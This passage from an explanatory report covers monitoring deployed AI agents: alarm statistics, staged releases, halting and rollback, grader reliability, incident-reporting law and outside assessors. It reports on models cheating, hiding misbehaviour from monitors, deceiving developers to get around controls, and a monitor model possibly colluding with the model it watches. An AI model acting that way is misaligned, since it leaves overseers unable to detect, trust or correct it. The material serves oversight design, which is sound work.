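The dispersion test ignores the order of the days. Agent B would get the same ratio if its two bad days were a week apart, or if they came last and the fault were still there. A sequential alarm uses the order and can go off on any day.

One of the most common methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The company keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each day it adds that day's failures and subtracts a fixed allowance, set between the normal daily count and the count it wants to detect. If the score falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. When the score reaches a set limit, the alarm goes off.

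Suppose the company grades 20,000 episodes a day and expects two failures a day at the normal rate, or four if the rate doubles. It sets the allowance at 3 and the limit at 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

None of these days would look alarming alone, but by day 7 the score has reached the limit. If the normal rate never changed, this method would give a false alarm about once in 190 days. If the rate doubles, the alarm goes off after 5.2 days on average. A simpler rule that triggers an alarm at seven failures in one day gives false alarms nearly as often, about once in 220 days, but takes nine days to catch the doubling.

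A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, and the right balance depends on how much harm a late alarm would do. The false-alarm figures assume that failures are independent and the normal rate is constant. If the company's own counts have a dispersion ratio of 2 or 3, it should set the limit by running the alarm on past data.

### Releasing to 1% of users first

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The company should choose this share at random and compare it with users of the old version over the same days, so that a change in the kind of work people bring affects both groups alike. Comparing the same days matters because rates can change a lot even within one release, as they did in ChatGPT.

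If the company runs a million episodes a month, a 1% trial covers only 10,000 of them. If the normal failure rate is 10 per 100,000 episodes, the company expects one failure a month in the trial. It would probably notice a tenfold increase within the month but would miss most doublings.

A longer trial won't reveal every fault either, since some appear only when most agents run the new version. In the earlier example, remote staff could answer 1,200 requests an hour from driverless cars and normally received 1,000. If a new version made cars ask for help 50% more often, a 1% trial would raise requests to only 1,005 an hour, and no car would wait any longer. A full release would raise them to 1,500, more than the staff could answer. The company could predict this from the trial by measuring requests per car on the new version and multiplying by the size of the fleet, but not from waiting times.

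Interactions between agents are harder to predict, because a few new agents in a shared project will mostly respond to old ones. As in the naming game, the new agents may change nothing until their share passes a threshold. A company can get closer to real conditions by giving the new version to every agent in a few separate projects, though ten agents may not behave as a thousand would. The company should therefore increase the share of agents running the new version in several steps and run the alarms at each step.

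### Events that can't wait for a rate

People who monitor the rates of events also have to immediately review any single event above some level of severity. If an agent wipes out a company's database, for example, they shouldn't wait for a second case to estimate the rate before investigating.

Pan and colleagues want the independent checks on an agent's risky actions to match their response to the danger. A slightly odd action might only trigger extra logging, while a more serious one might lead the system to pause the agent, ask a person, block the action or isolate the agent. They would judge the system by how many severe actions it misses, how many false alarms it raises, how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, and what share of unsafe actions it stops in time.

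False alarms can overwhelm the reviewers. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 episodes and each flag takes ten minutes to review, a million episodes a month create about 170 hours of work, roughly one full-time job. A hundred million episodes a month would take about a hundred reviewers. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss a larger share of severe actions.

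The company needs stress tests to learn what will happen under conditions that haven't occurred yet, because neither rates nor reviews can measure that. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to find failures faster: running many more tasks, putting errors or attacks into the inputs, and causing faults in the surroundings, such as a broken tool. A company could also cut off its agents' network during a test, or send its reviewers ten times the usual number of requests. These tests would show what breaks and at what level of stress, but not how often such a crisis will occur.

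The company also has to be able to stop many instances quickly. At about 1,400 episodes an hour, a fault could affect 700 episodes during a 30-minute review period. Restoring the old version of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, during which these agents would work on more than 33,000 episodes. A company should practice both halting its agents and rolling them back to an earlier version, and measure how long each takes.

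Halting agents can do harm. Waymo's stopped cars blocked traffic, and a coding agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The halt procedure therefore has to specify how agents can stop safely. Rolling back the model won't restore files the agent has already changed, and the old version may still use bad notes saved in the agent's long-term memory.

### Who checks the grader?

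All the rates in this section depend on the grader, which is usually a language model. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, as GPT-6 Astra's seems to, the measured failure rate may fall even though the agents behave as before.

Human review can't easily show how many rare failures a grader misses. If reviewers read 3,000 episodes that the grader passed and find nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound on missed failures is about 100 per 100,000, ten times the rate the company is trying to monitor. Reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate answers about mental health, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

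Planting known failures among the episodes is a more efficient check. If the grader catches 180 of 200, it catches 90% of failures of that kind, give or take about four percentage points. The company can repeat this after every change to the agents or the grader. But people can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. Records that don't depend on a language model, such as restored backups, refunds and customer complaints, may reveal others.

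Adding a second grader helps less if it misses the same failures as the first. If two graders each miss 10% of failures independently, both graders will miss the same 1% of failures. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli found between the errors of nine models, that share rises to 4.5%.

Dung and Mai (2025) make the same argument about safety measures in general in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one of every 10 billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten will fail in 10% of cases, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

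Dung and Mai examined which of seven general problems could defeat each of seven methods for making AI systems safe. Three methods that are easy to use with today's models, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaved well in training but generalized from it in dangerous ways. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They deliberately left out monitoring, which they consider promising because it works so differently from the other methods. That advantage would shrink if the monitor were a copy of the model it watches, since the two could share a blind spot or even cooperate.

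There is some evidence that current monitoring finds real problems. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed incidents that OpenAI had found in its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including cheating and concealed misbehavior. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited extensive monitoring and OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. However, METR notes that the misbehavior was fairly overt, and the same monitoring may still miss misbehavior that a model takes care to hide.

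### What companies have to report

Incident reporting laws mostly cover single severe events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

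New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both the Californian and European laws, including some that OpenAI uses only internally.

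None of these rules would normally reveal a change in a rate. If wrong deletions doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a month and each wasted an hour of somebody's time, no single deletion would be serious enough to report. A rise in the number of reports would also be hard to interpret, because the laws don't require developers to report how many episodes their agents completed. The raw counts of disengagements have the same weakness.

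### What outside assessors can see

Outsiders are beginning to get access to some of the missing information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organizations that will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. METR will use monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far to look for misbehavior that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

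Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff will see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models and many records of past training and test runs. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but they can say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

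In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this is far less than the "employee-like access" OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen.

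In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises METR employee-like access, but wide access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research and not misbehavior, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain how the redactions affected them.

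OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they won't measure how often agents fail for customers. Outsiders still depend on what companies choose to publish about those rates. A monthly count of each behavior would be much more useful if companies also published the number of episodes graded, the version of the grading instructions, and what the sample left out.
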